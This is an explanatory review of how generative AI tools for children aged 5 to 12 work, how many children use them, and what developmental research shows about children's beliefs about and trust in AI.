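# Designing generative AI tools for children aged 5 to 12: what follows from how children understand AI

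## What are these tools, and what changes in children between 5 and 12?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech or images in response to a request. Children between 5 and 12 meet it in chatbots, voice assistants, learning apps and toys that hold a conversation. Most of the products that talk or write use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. A conversational agent is any system that replies when a child talks or writes to it, whether or not it uses a language model. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri arrived in homes years before language models were good enough to run them. Most pre-2023 studies of children tested those older versions, which matched a request to a limited set of commands and answers.

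Companies built most generative AI technology for adults. A 6-year-old may be unable to read the warning at the bottom of the screen, may not know that a company wrote an AI character's lines, and may have no other source to check an answer against. These differences affect nearly every feature of a product, including some that look purely technical.

### How a spoken question becomes an answer

Suppose a 7-year-old asks a toy bear, "Do fish sleep?" The bear uses several separate pieces of software to produce an answer within a second or two.

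A microphone picks up the sound, and speech recognition software turns it into text by choosing the words that best fit the recording. The software makes mistakes more often with children than with adults. If the text comes out as "Do fish leap?", the later steps use that question, and the bear talks about salmon. At this step the designer decides how a child gives the tool information (by speaking, typing, tapping a picture or drawing) and what happens after a misunderstanding.

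The toy's software then adds instructions that the child never sees, called a system prompt. The developer writes them in ordinary language, and the software sends them to the model with the child's question and, usually, the conversation so far. The developer might tell the model to speak as a bear named Bruno, keep to two short sentences, avoid frightening subjects and suggest talking to a grown-up if the child sounds upset. A developer can edit a sentence to change whether Bruno claims to have feelings, whether he calls the child his friend, how he answers "Are you real?", or whether he solves a sum or only gives a hint. Models follow such instructions imperfectly, so the toy may not respond as the developer intended.

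Next, the language model generates the reply one fragment of text at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, the software adds one of the likelier ones, and this repeats until the reply is complete. The system doesn't look up facts about fish unless the developer has connected a search tool. False sentences come out as smoothly as true ones, so a child can't hear the difference. At this step, the designer decides which model to use, whether it can consult sources, and whether answers indicate any uncertainty.

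A safety filter, usually a separate program, scores the reply, and often the child's question too, for things like violence, sexual content or self-harm. If the score passes a limit, the software replaces the reply with a stock sentence. A very strict limit will also block a child's question about why a hamster died. Someone has to set that limit and decide whether the tool then changes the subject, sends the child to an adult or alerts a parent.

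Last, speech synthesis turns the text into sound. The designer chooses whether the voice is warm or flat, childlike or adult, humanlike or mechanical, and matches it to a face and body if the product has them.

Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one model that takes in sound and produces sound. The same choices remain, but they are harder to locate. A few choices are not part of any step, such as how long the company keeps the recording and whether a parent can read the conversation afterwards.

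### The main kinds of tool

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject and were designed for teenagers and adults. The most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Child versions of chatbots use the same sort of model with stricter instructions and filters, normally in an account that a parent controls. Tutors such as Khanmigo focus on schoolwork and may lead a pupil through steps where a general chatbot would simply give the answer. Story and picture makers turn a child's request into something to read or look at, with less conversation. AI toys put a language model in a physical body, often a soft one with a name.

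*Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, drew on research with children aged 8 to 17 and found that many did not appear to distinguish between different AI tools. Children also don't always choose to use AI, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results and messaging apps have added chatbots. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) quotes a teenager in Serbia who first encountered AI when an update added it to Snapchat, and who did not know who was answering.

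### How many children use them

The figures depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as AI. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* used parents' answers, as did a survey by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, covered in THE Journal's *Research* (2025). Children answered for themselves in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), in the Youth AI Safety Institute's figures and, in Germany, in Egmont's *Kinder Medien Monitor 2025* (2025). In France, the polling firm YouGov asked both parents and children, as reported in Euronews' *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (2026).

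| Country and date | Who answered | Ages | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2025 | Parents | 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 | Child uses AI chatbots: 3%, 7%, 15% | Pew Research Center |
| US, published March 2025 | Parents | 0–8 | Child has used AI for school-related learning: 29% | THE Journal |
| US, March 2026 | Children | 9–12 | Have used a chatbot: 58%; use any AI: 81%; use AI daily: 17% | Common Sense Media |
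| US, published October 2026 | Children | 9–12 | Have used a chatbot or AI companion: nearly half (36% at age 9, 55% at 11) | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| France, published October 2026 | Children | 11–12 | Use general AI tools weekly: 40% | Euronews |
| Germany, 2025 | Children | 6–9 | Had never heard of ChatGPT: 55% | Egmont |

Pew's 15% is far below Common Sense Media's 58%, even though Pew's group is older on average. Growth in use over the ten months between the surveys may explain part of the gap, and so may the wording, since "has used" is a lower bar than "uses". Parents are also unaware of some of their children's use. In the French poll, only 26% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds knew that their child used these tools, while 40% of the children reported using them weekly. Parents of the youngest children probably miss less, since chatbot use is harder to hide on a shared tablet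 than on a child's own phone. Pew Research Center found that 12% of parents of 5-to-7-year-olds say their child has their own smartphone, compared with about six in ten at 11 or 12.

Differences in question wording probably explain most of the gap between 29% and 3% among younger children. "AI for school-related learning" can include a reading app that adjusts its exercises, while Pew asked about chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini. French children's weekly use also rises from 40% to 56% when the question covers any type of generative AI, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026).

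Several of the largest surveys can't be split so neatly by age. Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues (2026), in *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI*, drew on answers from 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. About seven in ten reported using generative AI, but many of the younger ones reported little or no use. Newer British figures come from August and September 2026. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports the headline figure, and Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives it as 81% of internet users aged 8 to 17 in the previous six months, though teenagers raise that figure.

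The evidence on children under 8 is thin, but it suggests that only a minority use chatbots. In the German survey, 76% of the 6-to-9-year-olds who had heard of ChatGPT did not use it or anything similar, which means roughly one in ten of the whole age group did. Voice assistants are more common. Pew Research Center puts their use at 36% for ages 5 to 7, 46% for 8 to 10 and 53% for 11 to 12. In mid-2025, American children aged 5 to 7 were about twelve times as likely to use a voice assistant as a chatbot, as far as their parents knew. Toys may change this. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports that nearly half of 1,004 US parents of children aged 0 to 8, surveyed in December 2025, had bought an AI toy or considered buying one. Because that figure includes parents who only considered it, it doesn't show how many children own one.

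Among American 9-to-12-year-olds who use AI, 91% told Common Sense Media that they use it for fun, 74% for schoolwork and 74% for making things such as pictures and stories. About 42% had asked it about their health or body, which few designers of homework helpers have probably planned for.

### What changes between 5 and 12

Reading and typing change the most visibly. At 5, most children in English-speaking countries know their letters and are beginning to sound out words, but a full sentence on a screen is hard work. Many read simple text alone by 7 or 8, and by 9 or 10 they can usually read fluently enough to learn from a page. Children learning to read Finnish or Spanish, where spelling follows sound closely, tend to reach these stages sooner. Typing develops later than reading because it requires spelling and finding the keys. Speech removes only some of the difficulty. An industry professional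 interviewed for the Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood* complained that designers expect a 5-year-old to cope with a voice interface because talking comes easily, when the hard part is understanding that the voice belongs to a generated character and not to a real person.

Children begin to tell living from non-living things early, but take years to do it reliably. In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported that young children treat the sun, clouds and other things that move as alive. Later researchers found that he had underrated them, and that 5-year-olds generally know that a dog eats and grows and a rock does neither. Many children of 5 or 6 still deny that plants are alive, because plants don't seem to do anything. Children develop a biological idea of life, which includes feeding, growth, reproduction and death, over the primary school years. A talking machine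 is hard for them to classify because it answers like a person but has no living body.

At 5, children partly understand that other people have beliefs of their own. In the classic test, a child watches one doll put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Another doll then moves the marble to a box. Asked where the first doll will look, most 3-year-olds say the box, where the marble really is, while most 5-year-olds say the basket. Between about 6 and 8, children get better at following what one person thinks another person thinks, and at seeing that two people can take the same ambiguous remark differently. They also get better at spotting sarcasm and sales talk, though many take longer still to see through advertising. This matters for AI because the people who shaped Bruno's lines are absent, so to wonder why the bear's lines invite another chat, a child has to think about the aims of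 a company they have never met.

Children also begin to judge who is a reliable source before they start school, and they improve slowly. By 4 or 5, children who have heard one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another get them wrong tend to ask the accurate speaker their next question. They are also swayed by traits that have little to do with accuracy, such as confidence or kindness. From about 7 they begin to discount claims that suit the speaker, and by 11 or 12 many can compare two sources and explain why one deserves more weight, though they don't always do so. Learning from a source takes much less skill than judging it. Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) that children can already learn information from technology by preschool age.

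These ages are averages, drawn mostly from children in North America and Europe. One class of 7-year-olds can include a child who reads novels and a child who can't yet read a menu. Disability, speaking a second language at home and familiarity with devices all affect what a child can do, and a child who manages something in a quiet room with a researcher may fail at it when tired. Age labels on products are rough guides at best, and published advice is often less precise. The Digital Wellness Lab found that most recommendations group together everyone from birth to 17.

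### From a finding to a design choice

Justifying a design choice with research requires both a finding about children and an assumption about what is good for them. People often leave out the assumption, usually because it seems too obvious to state.

Suppose an experiment showed that 6-year-olds talk for twice as long to a toy bear that says it missed them. Two designers could accept this result and still disagree about whether to keep the line. One who thinks long conversations are good for a child's language would keep it, while one who thinks a toy should not draw a child away from the family would cut it. Parents split in much the same way. In the SSRS survey, most did not want an AI toy to act as their child's friend, but nearly one in five did. Further studies could narrow the dispute by measuring whether the extra talk builds vocabulary or takes time away from brothers and sisters,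 but they could not measure how much time with siblings a larger vocabulary is worth.

Other disagreements come mainly from missing facts. When the Digital Wellness Lab brought together 15 US experts in July 2025, they differed over whether presenting an AI as a friendly non-human character helps young children or confuses them in a new way. People who all want to avoid confusing children could still disagree about this. Comparing two versions of the same character with 5-year-olds and 8-year-olds could help considerably in answering the question.

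## What do children think an AI is?

Part of the experts' disagreement about friendly AI characters was over what young children think these characters are. Researchers have asked children about this in many ways, and summaries of the answers tend to combine four separate questions: whether an AI is alive, whether it can think, whether it can feel, and whether it chooses what it does. A 6-year-old can be sure that Alexa isn't alive, fairly sure that it thinks, and unsure whether it gets sad, without contradicting themselves.

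Whether an AI is alive is a question about biology, while the other three questions are about whether it has a mind. Psychologists often divide the mind into agency (planning and choosing) and experience (feeling and sensing). Thinking is part of agency, while fear and hunger are part of experience. Many adults would say a chess computer has some agency but no experience. Children also make distinctions of this kind, but they don't always draw the line where adults do. Much of the evidence comes from children's responses to voice assistants without a language model, or to short videos of them.

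### Is it alive?

Developmental psychologists call the line between living and non-living things the animate-inanimate distinction. Children judge whether something is alive partly from cues such as whether it moves by itself, has a face or responds to what they do. A smart speaker responds to children but has no face and doesn't move by itself.

Xu (2020), in *Learning with Conversational Agents*, asked 28 children aged 3 to 6 about a Google Home Mini, a small speaker with Google's voice assistant. (Xu also published the work as a paper with Mark Warschauer, which later researchers usually cite.) Each child first spent about 40 minutes with the speaker, chatting, listening to a story and asking it anything they liked. Then they described it and drew what might be inside. One child drew a girl in a dress and explained that she had no arms. About 17% of the children (roughly five) called the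 speaker a human or a girl. Most called it a device, a machine or a phone. Others said it was like a person but not a person, or that it was magic.

Age made a large difference. Only 3-year-olds took the speaker for a living being, and every 6-year-old described it as an object. The 28 children were spread over four years of age, so few can have been 6, but research with older children points the same way. Festerling and Siraj (2020) asked 6-to-10-year-olds what Alexa was, and many talked about computer chips and hard disks. Some argued that a machine could never be cleverer than its maker, because people put their own intelligence into the machines they build. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) cites work by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch in which children said that voice assistants are not alive and cannot breathe.

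Some researchers think the in-between answers are signs of a new category in children's minds, neither person nor thing. They may be right, or these children may have lacked a word for a machine that talks. "Like a person but not a person" is a decent description, and many adults would find it hard to give a better one.

### Can it think, and can it feel?

The most detailed figures come from *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023), an interview study of 127 children aged 4 to 11 in the northeastern United States. The children watched videos of about 20 seconds showing an Alexa speaker, a Roomba robot vacuum and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. After each video, an interviewer asked whether the machine could think, had feelings, got scared, felt hungry and so on. A child who said yes then chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", so each answer had a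 score from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding questions that the same children tend to answer alike. One group of questions covered bodily and emotional experience, another the mind, and a third how people should treat the machine. The groups differed a little from machine to machine. For Alexa, answers about having feelings and getting upset were more closely related to answers about thinking than to answers about hunger or pain. So a child who says that Alexa has feelings may mean something closer to a mood or an attitude in conversation, and probably isn't imagining a body that hurts.

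Alexa averaged 1.06 on the mind questions, roughly "a little bit", compared with 1.19 for Nao and 0.66 for the Roomba. Scores fell by about 0.16 for each year of age. Since the average child was 7 and a half, that decline implies a score for Alexa of about 1.5 at age 5 and about 0.5 at age 11. Experience scores were lower for Alexa and the Roomba, with no reliable difference between the two, and also fell with age. Flanagan told Duke University that children think Alexa can think, can choose to speak and has emotions. That simpler summary is broadly right, but most of these children did not attribute a rich inner life to Alexa.

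Other studies found much the same pattern, with children more likely to attribute thinking than feeling. In Xu's group of 3-to-6-year-olds, most said the speaker could think and remember, and fewer said it had emotions. They often explained their answers by mentioning that it talked back. Brink (2018) showed videos of a humanoid robot to people aged 3 to 17. Over half attributed little agency and little experience to it, while about a quarter attributed a lot of agency but very little experience.

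Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021) studied how 6-to-10-year-olds saw a voice assistant they already knew. The children thought it had some intelligence and some capacity for friendship, but the older ones were less likely to think it had social and emotional qualities. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) reported a similar age difference with an assistant that was new to the children, with 4-and-5-year-olds attributing more human-like characteristics to it than 7-and-8-year-olds did.

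In Scotland, Andries and Robertson used questionnaires and interviews with children aged 6 to 11 about the smart speakers in their homes. Most overestimated how intelligent the speakers were, and they were uncertain about whether the speakers had feelings or agency. This uncertainty is easy to miss in an average, because a score in the middle of the scale can come from children who firmly believe that a speaker has these qualities to some degree, or from children who have never thought about it and are guessing.

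Whether a child overestimates a machine also depends on the machine. A child who thought those older speakers understood nearly everything was badly wrong, but the same belief about a 2026 chatbot would be less wrong. Older findings on whether children think machines feel probably apply to new systems better than older findings on whether children think they are intelligent, because machines' abilities have changed much more than the reasons to believe they feel.

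### Does it choose?

Flanagan, Rottman and Howard (2021) found that children aged 5 to 7 thought a robot and a human child had a similar ability to choose. A later study by Flanagan and colleagues made it harder for children to answer yes without thinking. For example, the interviewer said that someone had programmed a Roomba to clean only the bedroom and that it was cleaning the bedroom today, then asked whether it had to do that or could choose to do something else.

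About 58% of children said Alexa could choose to do otherwise, compared with 57% for the Roomba and 54% for Nao. This belief also fades with age, as the odds of that answer fell by around 37% with each year.

Children said the vacuum could choose as often as they said the talking speaker could, which is strange because they thought the vacuum had much less of a mind. Perhaps some of them took "could choose" to mean "would be able to", since a Roomba is able to clean a living room. The children also heard about a robot that ran over someone's toe, and hardly any of them thought it had done so on purpose (3% for the Roomba, 7% for Nao).

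### Two speakers called Paisia

Asking children directly about minds has limits, because their answers depend on what they mean by "think". In *Theory of AI Mind*, Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023) instead had children predict what a device would do, using an adapted version of the false-belief test with the marble and the basket.

The child watches videos of a man named Scotty. In the office, Scotty tells a smart speaker called Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He asks it to play his favourite song, and it plays that one. He then walks into the dining room, where a second speaker, also called Paisia, has the same voice but a different shape and colour. He tells this one that his favourite song is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and it plays that. Then he goes back to the office and asks the first Paisia for his favourite song. The video stops, and the experimenter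 asks the child which song this Paisia will play.

Other participants saw the same story with two women called Paisia instead of two speakers. For people the answer is easy. The woman in the office never heard about the spider song, so she will play "The Wheels on the Bus". Connected speakers in one house usually draw on a single account, so news given to one reaches the other, and the office speaker should play the spider song. (The researchers swapped the songs and rooms around for different participants.)

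Most of the 57 adults chose the first song for the women, and most chose the second for the speakers. Owning several connected speakers made no detectable difference to adults' answers. The 131 children, aged 3 to 8, took part over video calls. Their answers about people closely tracked their scores on ordinary false-belief questions, which suggests that the new task measured what it was supposed to. They answered in much the same way about speakers, and by about 5 they expected each speaker to remember only what Scotty had told it. The oldest children with several speakers at home seemed to be starting to answer differently, but the statistical test did not support this.

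Dietz and colleagues conclude that children first make sense of conversational AI by using what they know about people. The result fits that conclusion, but a child could give the same answer without thinking of the speaker as a person. The child might think that each speaker stores its own information, as a notebook does, and not know that the memory is on a company's computers. A third condition, with two unconnected recording machines, would help to tell these explanations apart.

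Either way, children of this age seem not to expect what they tell one device to turn up in another. Whether it does depends on the product, and even an adult would have to check the settings to know. A chatbot used on a phone and a tablet may share a memory across both if they use the same account, while two toys from the same shop may share nothing.

### What do they think happens inside generative AI?

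There is less evidence about the newer systems. *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of children aged 5 to 12 at museums in the San Francisco Bay Area, the first with 18 children and the second with 15. A researcher typed the children's questions into ChatGPT and read out the replies, then typed their requests into the image generator DALL-E and showed them the pictures.

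The first group answered most of the questions about AI before trying either system. Thirteen of the 18 said AI is not a person. Half said it can think for itself, and 11 said it can tell good from bad. Twelve said it can't get upset, and 15 said it can't feel hunger, pain or tickles. So again, more children believed AI can think than believed it can feel. However, only 3 of the 18 said they knew what AI was, and many of the others were presumably thinking of robots, Alexa or something from a film.

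The second group answered both before and after using the systems. The share who said that AI has feelings fell from 47% to 33%, and the share who said it can get upset fell from 60% to 33%. Not everyone answered the second time. The later percentages fit about a dozen children, so the fall from 60% to 33% was probably from nine children out of 15 to four out of 12. If the children who dropped out had mostly said yes at first, their absence would explain much of the fall. But some children could plausibly have changed their minds, because they had just heard an adult read ChatGPT's answers aloud, and in 2023 it usually answered questions about itself with a reminder that it was an AI and had no feelings.

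For how children explain what AI does, the best source is Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*. At a science outreach event at the University of Washington, 106 children in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, solved puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle they had to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. Each child then wrote down whether AI could solve such puzzles and, if so, how. The researchers sorted the explanations into three kinds of almost equal size:

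| Explanation | Children (of 106) | What a child wrote |
|---|---|---|
| AI is naturally smart | 34 | "because they are really smart" |
| AI follows rules or information that people give it | 34 | "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too" |
| AI learns patterns from data | 38 | "they need to be trained and have a really big data set" |

The idea that AI is naturally smart became rarer with each grade and disappeared after grade 6, when children are about 11 or 12. By grade 7, the most common explanation was that AI learns from data. In the younger grades, some children pointed to speed as proof of intelligence, and one reasoned that AI could probably solve the puzzles because it had probably made them. The view that AI can do whatever its programmers can do resembles what Festerling and Siraj heard about Alexa. That view was a fair account of older software, but it describes language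 models poorly because nobody writes the rules a language model uses to pick its next words.

Some of the change with age may come from children learning to write better. "Because they are really smart" is easy for a 9-year-old to write, and may not be everything the child thinks. The sample was also uneven, with only two children in grade 3 and eight in grade 8, and families who go to a science event probably talk about computers more than most. The kinds of AI a child had used made no reliable difference, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach a child much about how it works.

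Children also underestimate AI. Dangol and colleagues asked eight children aged 7 to 14 to invent puzzles that AI couldn't solve. One wrote a riddle that depended on a double meaning. A 14-year-old drew a ghost, a unicorn, a witch and a zombie and asked which was the odd one out, reasoning that only someone with human experience could tell. Current models solve puzzles like these easily. Several children were also sure that AI can't search the web, which many chatbots now do, so what a child learned about AI's limits two years ago may already be wrong.

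In *Designing Interactive AI Literacy Systems that Support Children's Critical and Reflective Engagement*, Dangol (2026) argues that people struggle to form accurate ideas about systems whose workings are hidden, which contributes to overestimation. The paper describes two systems that change what children get to see. In AI Puzzlers, children solve a grid puzzle, watch an AI attempt it, and compare the AI's answer with its explanation. The AI sometimes gave a wrong grid, and children rewrote their hints to help it. In EcoPrompt, children drew where AI gets its energy, and one traced it back along power lines to solar power. EcoPrompt includes a tutorial on data centres, so the drawings may show what children had just learned rather than what they would have said unprompted.

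Based on their findings, Dangol and colleagues recommend explaining a system in two stages, first the general pattern (that a language model predicts words) and then why it gave a particular answer. The proposal is sensible, but their study didn't test it.

### Do children think it is a person?

People often cite the questions children ask AI as evidence that children think it has a life of its own. Five- and six-year-olds given a voice assistant at home mostly ask it for facts, but they also ask how old it is and what its favourite colour is. Children aged 8 to 10 asked a generative AI chatbot whether it went to school.

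Children might ask an AI about itself for fun or to see what happens. Some of the questions children asked ChatGPT in the study by Kosoy and colleagues sound like an interrogation. An 8-year-old asked, "Be honest, are you a human?" Others asked whether it was lying, or "Are you just doing this so the government will pay you $10,000?" A child who had decided that ChatGPT was a person wouldn't need to ask whether it was human. A 5-year-old's question, "What do you like to play?", is harder to interpret. It could be sincere, the start of a game, or just politeness.

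Personal questions also become less common with use. Kanda and colleagues (2007) placed a robot with primary-school children for two months and saw such questions decline. Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) reported a similar shift with a generative AI chatbot, from questions about its life towards requests for information and help. The decline is only weak evidence that the early questions were mostly novelty and play. Researchers have read it that way because children who believed they were making a friend should grow more personal over time, but children also stop asking a friend's age once they know it. The children who tested the machine with trick questions are better evidence.

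Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, review research on anthropomorphism, the human habit of treating non-human things as if they were human. People can anthropomorphize in what they do, feel and believe, and these don't have to agree. A child who feeds a teddy bear, for example, knows that the bear isn't eating. Festerling and Siraj therefore argue that children's anthropomorphism is neither simple confusion nor just pretend play. They also point out that children seldom see adults talking seriously to a teddy bear but often see them talking to a voice assistant such as Alexa, and may reasonably conclude that it is a proper thing to talk to.

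Kindness towards machines is similarly ambiguous. Oh, Zhang and Xu asked children whether it was okay to leave Alexa in the cold or throw it in a box, and why. The children worried less about Alexa suffering than about losing something useful and expensive, and one compared mistreating Alexa to buying a whole house and smashing it.

Children's answers about hitting and yelling in the study by Flanagan and colleagues fit this well. They objected to mistreating the Roomba about as strongly as to mistreating Alexa or Nao, even though they thought the Roomba had the least mind. If they were answering out of concern for the machine's feelings, they should have objected less to mistreating the Roomba. Children also hear "don't hit" and "don't shout" many times a day, usually with no discussion of who or what can suffer.

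Cohn and colleagues (2024) had adults and children aged 7 to 12 talk to Alexa and then asked how much it was like a real person. Around 30 to 40% of each group said that it was, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. We wouldn't conclude from this that a third of adults believe Alexa is a person, so the same answer from children may not show that they believe it either.

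Most children over 5 therefore don't believe that AI is a person, at least judging by what they say when asked, though some 3-year-olds do seem to believe it. A child who knows that a toy isn't a person can still feel hurt by it, or feel rude for switching it off.

### How the question shapes the answer

Preschool children in particular tend to say yes when an adult asks them a yes/no question, especially about an unfamiliar subject. Suppose that 4 children in a group of 20 believe an AI has feelings and the other 16 have no opinion. If half of the undecided children say yes to be agreeable, the researcher will count 12 yeses and report that 60% of children think AI has feelings. This tendency weakens during the early school years, so some of the decline with age in these studies could come from children saying yes less readily rather than from a change in their ideas about machines.

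A follow-up question about degree helps because a percentage of yes answers doesn't distinguish children who mean "a little bit" from those who mean "a lot". But the scale has to include zero. Kosoy and colleagues asked how much AI thinks for itself on a scale that began at "a little bit", so children could not answer "not at all". The average was 2.22 out of 3, although only half the children had said that AI could think for itself.

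Forced choices cause a related problem. Flanagan and colleagues asked whether each machine was more like a person or a computer, with no option in between. Xu let children describe the speaker in their own words, which brought out the "like a person but not a person" answers. Small changes in wording matter as well. In the first group studied by Kosoy and colleagues, 28% said that AI is a person, while in the second 73% treated it as human-like before using it. The groups were tiny and contained different children, which may explain part of the gap, but it is also much easier for AI to count as human-like than as a person.

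Some words mean something different when applied to machines. As children got older, they became less likely to say that a programmed robot could choose to do otherwise, but more likely to say that it did its ordinary programmed job "on purpose". These answers are compatible, because a machine can do something on purpose in the sense of doing what somebody designed it for. Flanagan and colleagues had foreseen this ambiguity, so they asked about choice separately. Sixteen children seemed confused by the word "programmed" or asked what it meant, and were given an explanation. Thirteen of them said the machines could choose, compared with about half of the other children. This gap probably has more to do with who understood the question than with the effect of the explanation.

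Children's answers can also depend on what happens before the question. The speaker in Xu's study asked each child for a favourite colour, and if the child said blue, it replied that blue was its favourite too. After a story and some free conversation with the speaker, an adult asked the child whether the speaker had feelings. Some children may just have believed what the speaker told them.

### What is firm at 5 to 7, and at 8 to 12

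The best-supported conclusion about children aged 5 to 7 is that most know a voice assistant is not a living person but still believe it does some kind of thinking. Several research teams found this with different devices and methods. Children this age probably also attribute more feelings to machines than older children do. It is hard to estimate how many 6-year-olds sincerely believe that a speaker can be sad, because their answers vary so much with the wording of the question. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to generative AI, which answers more fluently than voice assistants and can talk at length about its supposed feelings. The ChatGPT study included too few children of this age to settle that question.

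Between 8 and 12, children attribute less feeling and less freedom of choice to machines, and many can say that people made the system. They rarely think it is alive, but they have a much weaker grasp of how it works. A child may say that AI is just smart, that programmers told it the answers or that it learned from data, and children in the same class will often disagree. Most of the figures come from the United States, often from museums, universities and families who volunteer for research, so children with less exposure to technology may develop these ideas later or in a different way.

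## When do children believe an AI, and how should it show that it can be wrong?

A child who knows that a smart speaker isn't alive may still believe every answer it gives. Deciding whether to believe an answer is separate from deciding what kind of thing produced it, and children practise judging what to believe with people long before they use a chatbot. Psychologists call this selective trust, which means having reasons to believe some sources over others.

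### Accuracy, confidence and explanation

In the usual experiment, one speaker correctly names familiar things, such as a cow, and another gets them wrong. Most 4- and 5-year-olds then prefer to learn from the accurate speaker. Researchers can replace past accuracy with another cue, such as how sure each speaker sounds, or make two cues conflict.

*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* found that a speaker's confidence swayed preschoolers a little, but a record of mistakes outweighed it. When the children knew only that one speaker sounded more confident than the other, they took the confident speaker's answer on 58.8% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Another group first saw the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals, and took that speaker's answer on about 40% of trials.

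Children at home seldom notice a chatbot's mistakes because they mostly ask about things they don't know. They have only its confident tone to judge by, whereas the children in the experiment could spot mistakes because they all knew what a cow is. A researcher writing in Scientific American describes experiments in which even 4-year-olds looked for more evidence before accepting a claim if they had noticed earlier misinformation on the same platform. Children who had seen no errors there did almost no checking. A tool that is nearly always right therefore gives a child very little reason to check the answers it gets wrong.

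Children don't always become more sceptical of machines as they get older. Koh's *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans* reports a preschool experiment in which the younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones did not. A study presented to the Society for Research in Child Development found that, among 4-to-8-year-olds, the younger children were wary of unfamiliar search engines, while the older ones trusted familiar and unfamiliar ones equally. Perhaps the older children had learned that search engines generally work well, which is a reasonable lesson but would also lead them to trust a bad one.

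### Alexa against the teacher

Children can also judge an answer by how well it explains. A circular explanation only restates the question, such as saying that a lamp lights up because someone switched it on. A noncircular explanation adds a cause, such as electricity flowing through a completed circuit. From about age 4, children tend to prefer noncircular explanations when people give them.

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested whether children hold machines to the same standard as people. The children were aged 4 to 6 and took part over Zoom. In the first experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you", and in the second, 167 chose between a voice assistant and a teacher. The assistant was Alexa, Siri or Google Home, whichever the child knew best, and was shown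 only as a photograph. An experimenter asked which source the child would rather ask a question, such as how fish breathe underwater. The experimenter then read out a circular explanation from one source and a noncircular one from the other, and asked which the child liked. The noncircular explanation always came from the assistant for half the children and from the person for the other half.

Children preferred the assistant to both the other child and the teacher, for asking questions and for explanations. Six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than 4-year-olds did.

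The findings on explanation quality are harder to interpret. Haber and colleagues suggest that children judged the teacher's explanations by their quality but often ignored the quality of the assistant's. The children's first round of choices fits this. Over all five topics, though, children who sided with the assistant in the second experiment were also more likely to do so when it had the better explanation. The design makes it hard to tell whether children were responding to the quality of the teacher's explanation or the assistant's. Whenever the teacher's explanation was good, the assistant's was circular, and a child who rejected a circular explanation from the teacher could only choose the assistant.

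The separate ratings avoid this problem because the experimenter also asked whether each source was "very good or not very good" at explaining. Children rated the teacher as good after noncircular explanations, but were about evenly split on the teacher after circular ones. They rated the assistant as good in both cases. This is decent evidence that children are less likely to rate a familiar device poorly than a teacher after a poor explanation, at least at ages 4 to 6.

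There are reasons not to generalize further from this result. The children knew the assistant's brand, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. The question "Do you like what Alexa said?" measures liking, which need not mean belief. And none of the explanations came from a language model, which rarely gives an answer as empty as "fish breathe under the water". A modern chatbot is more likely to give a fluent, causal explanation that is false, and a preference for noncircular explanations doesn't protect children against that.

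Children's trust may also depend on the subject. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student poster from the University of Michigan, children preferred to ask a person about their health. They thought a chatbot was fast and perhaps accurate, but unable to experience anything or empathize. Those shortcomings matter less when the question is how fish breathe, which may partly explain why the children in the Zoom experiments were happy to ask Alexa.

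### What children do when an AI gets it wrong

In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) watched 21 children aged 6 to 11 use AI Puzzlers, the grid-puzzle game described earlier. Its puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection first built to test AI. The game's AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The children expected GPT-4o to succeed, mainly because they had found the puzzles easy themselves. One 6-year-old's reason was "Because AI kind of knows everything." When GPT-4o filled the grid with the wrong colours, her group burst out laughing. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently saw the mistakes at once, because they could compare its grid with the correct one. After the AI had failed nine times in a row, an 8-year-old reasonably predicted that it would solve the next puzzle "faster but incorrectly".

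They also asked the AI to explain itself, but according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, the explanation often didn't match the grid the AI had just produced. In a second session, the children typed hints. One group began with "Make a pattern of the colors and gray", added the word "alternating", then asked for a white background, but still didn't get one.

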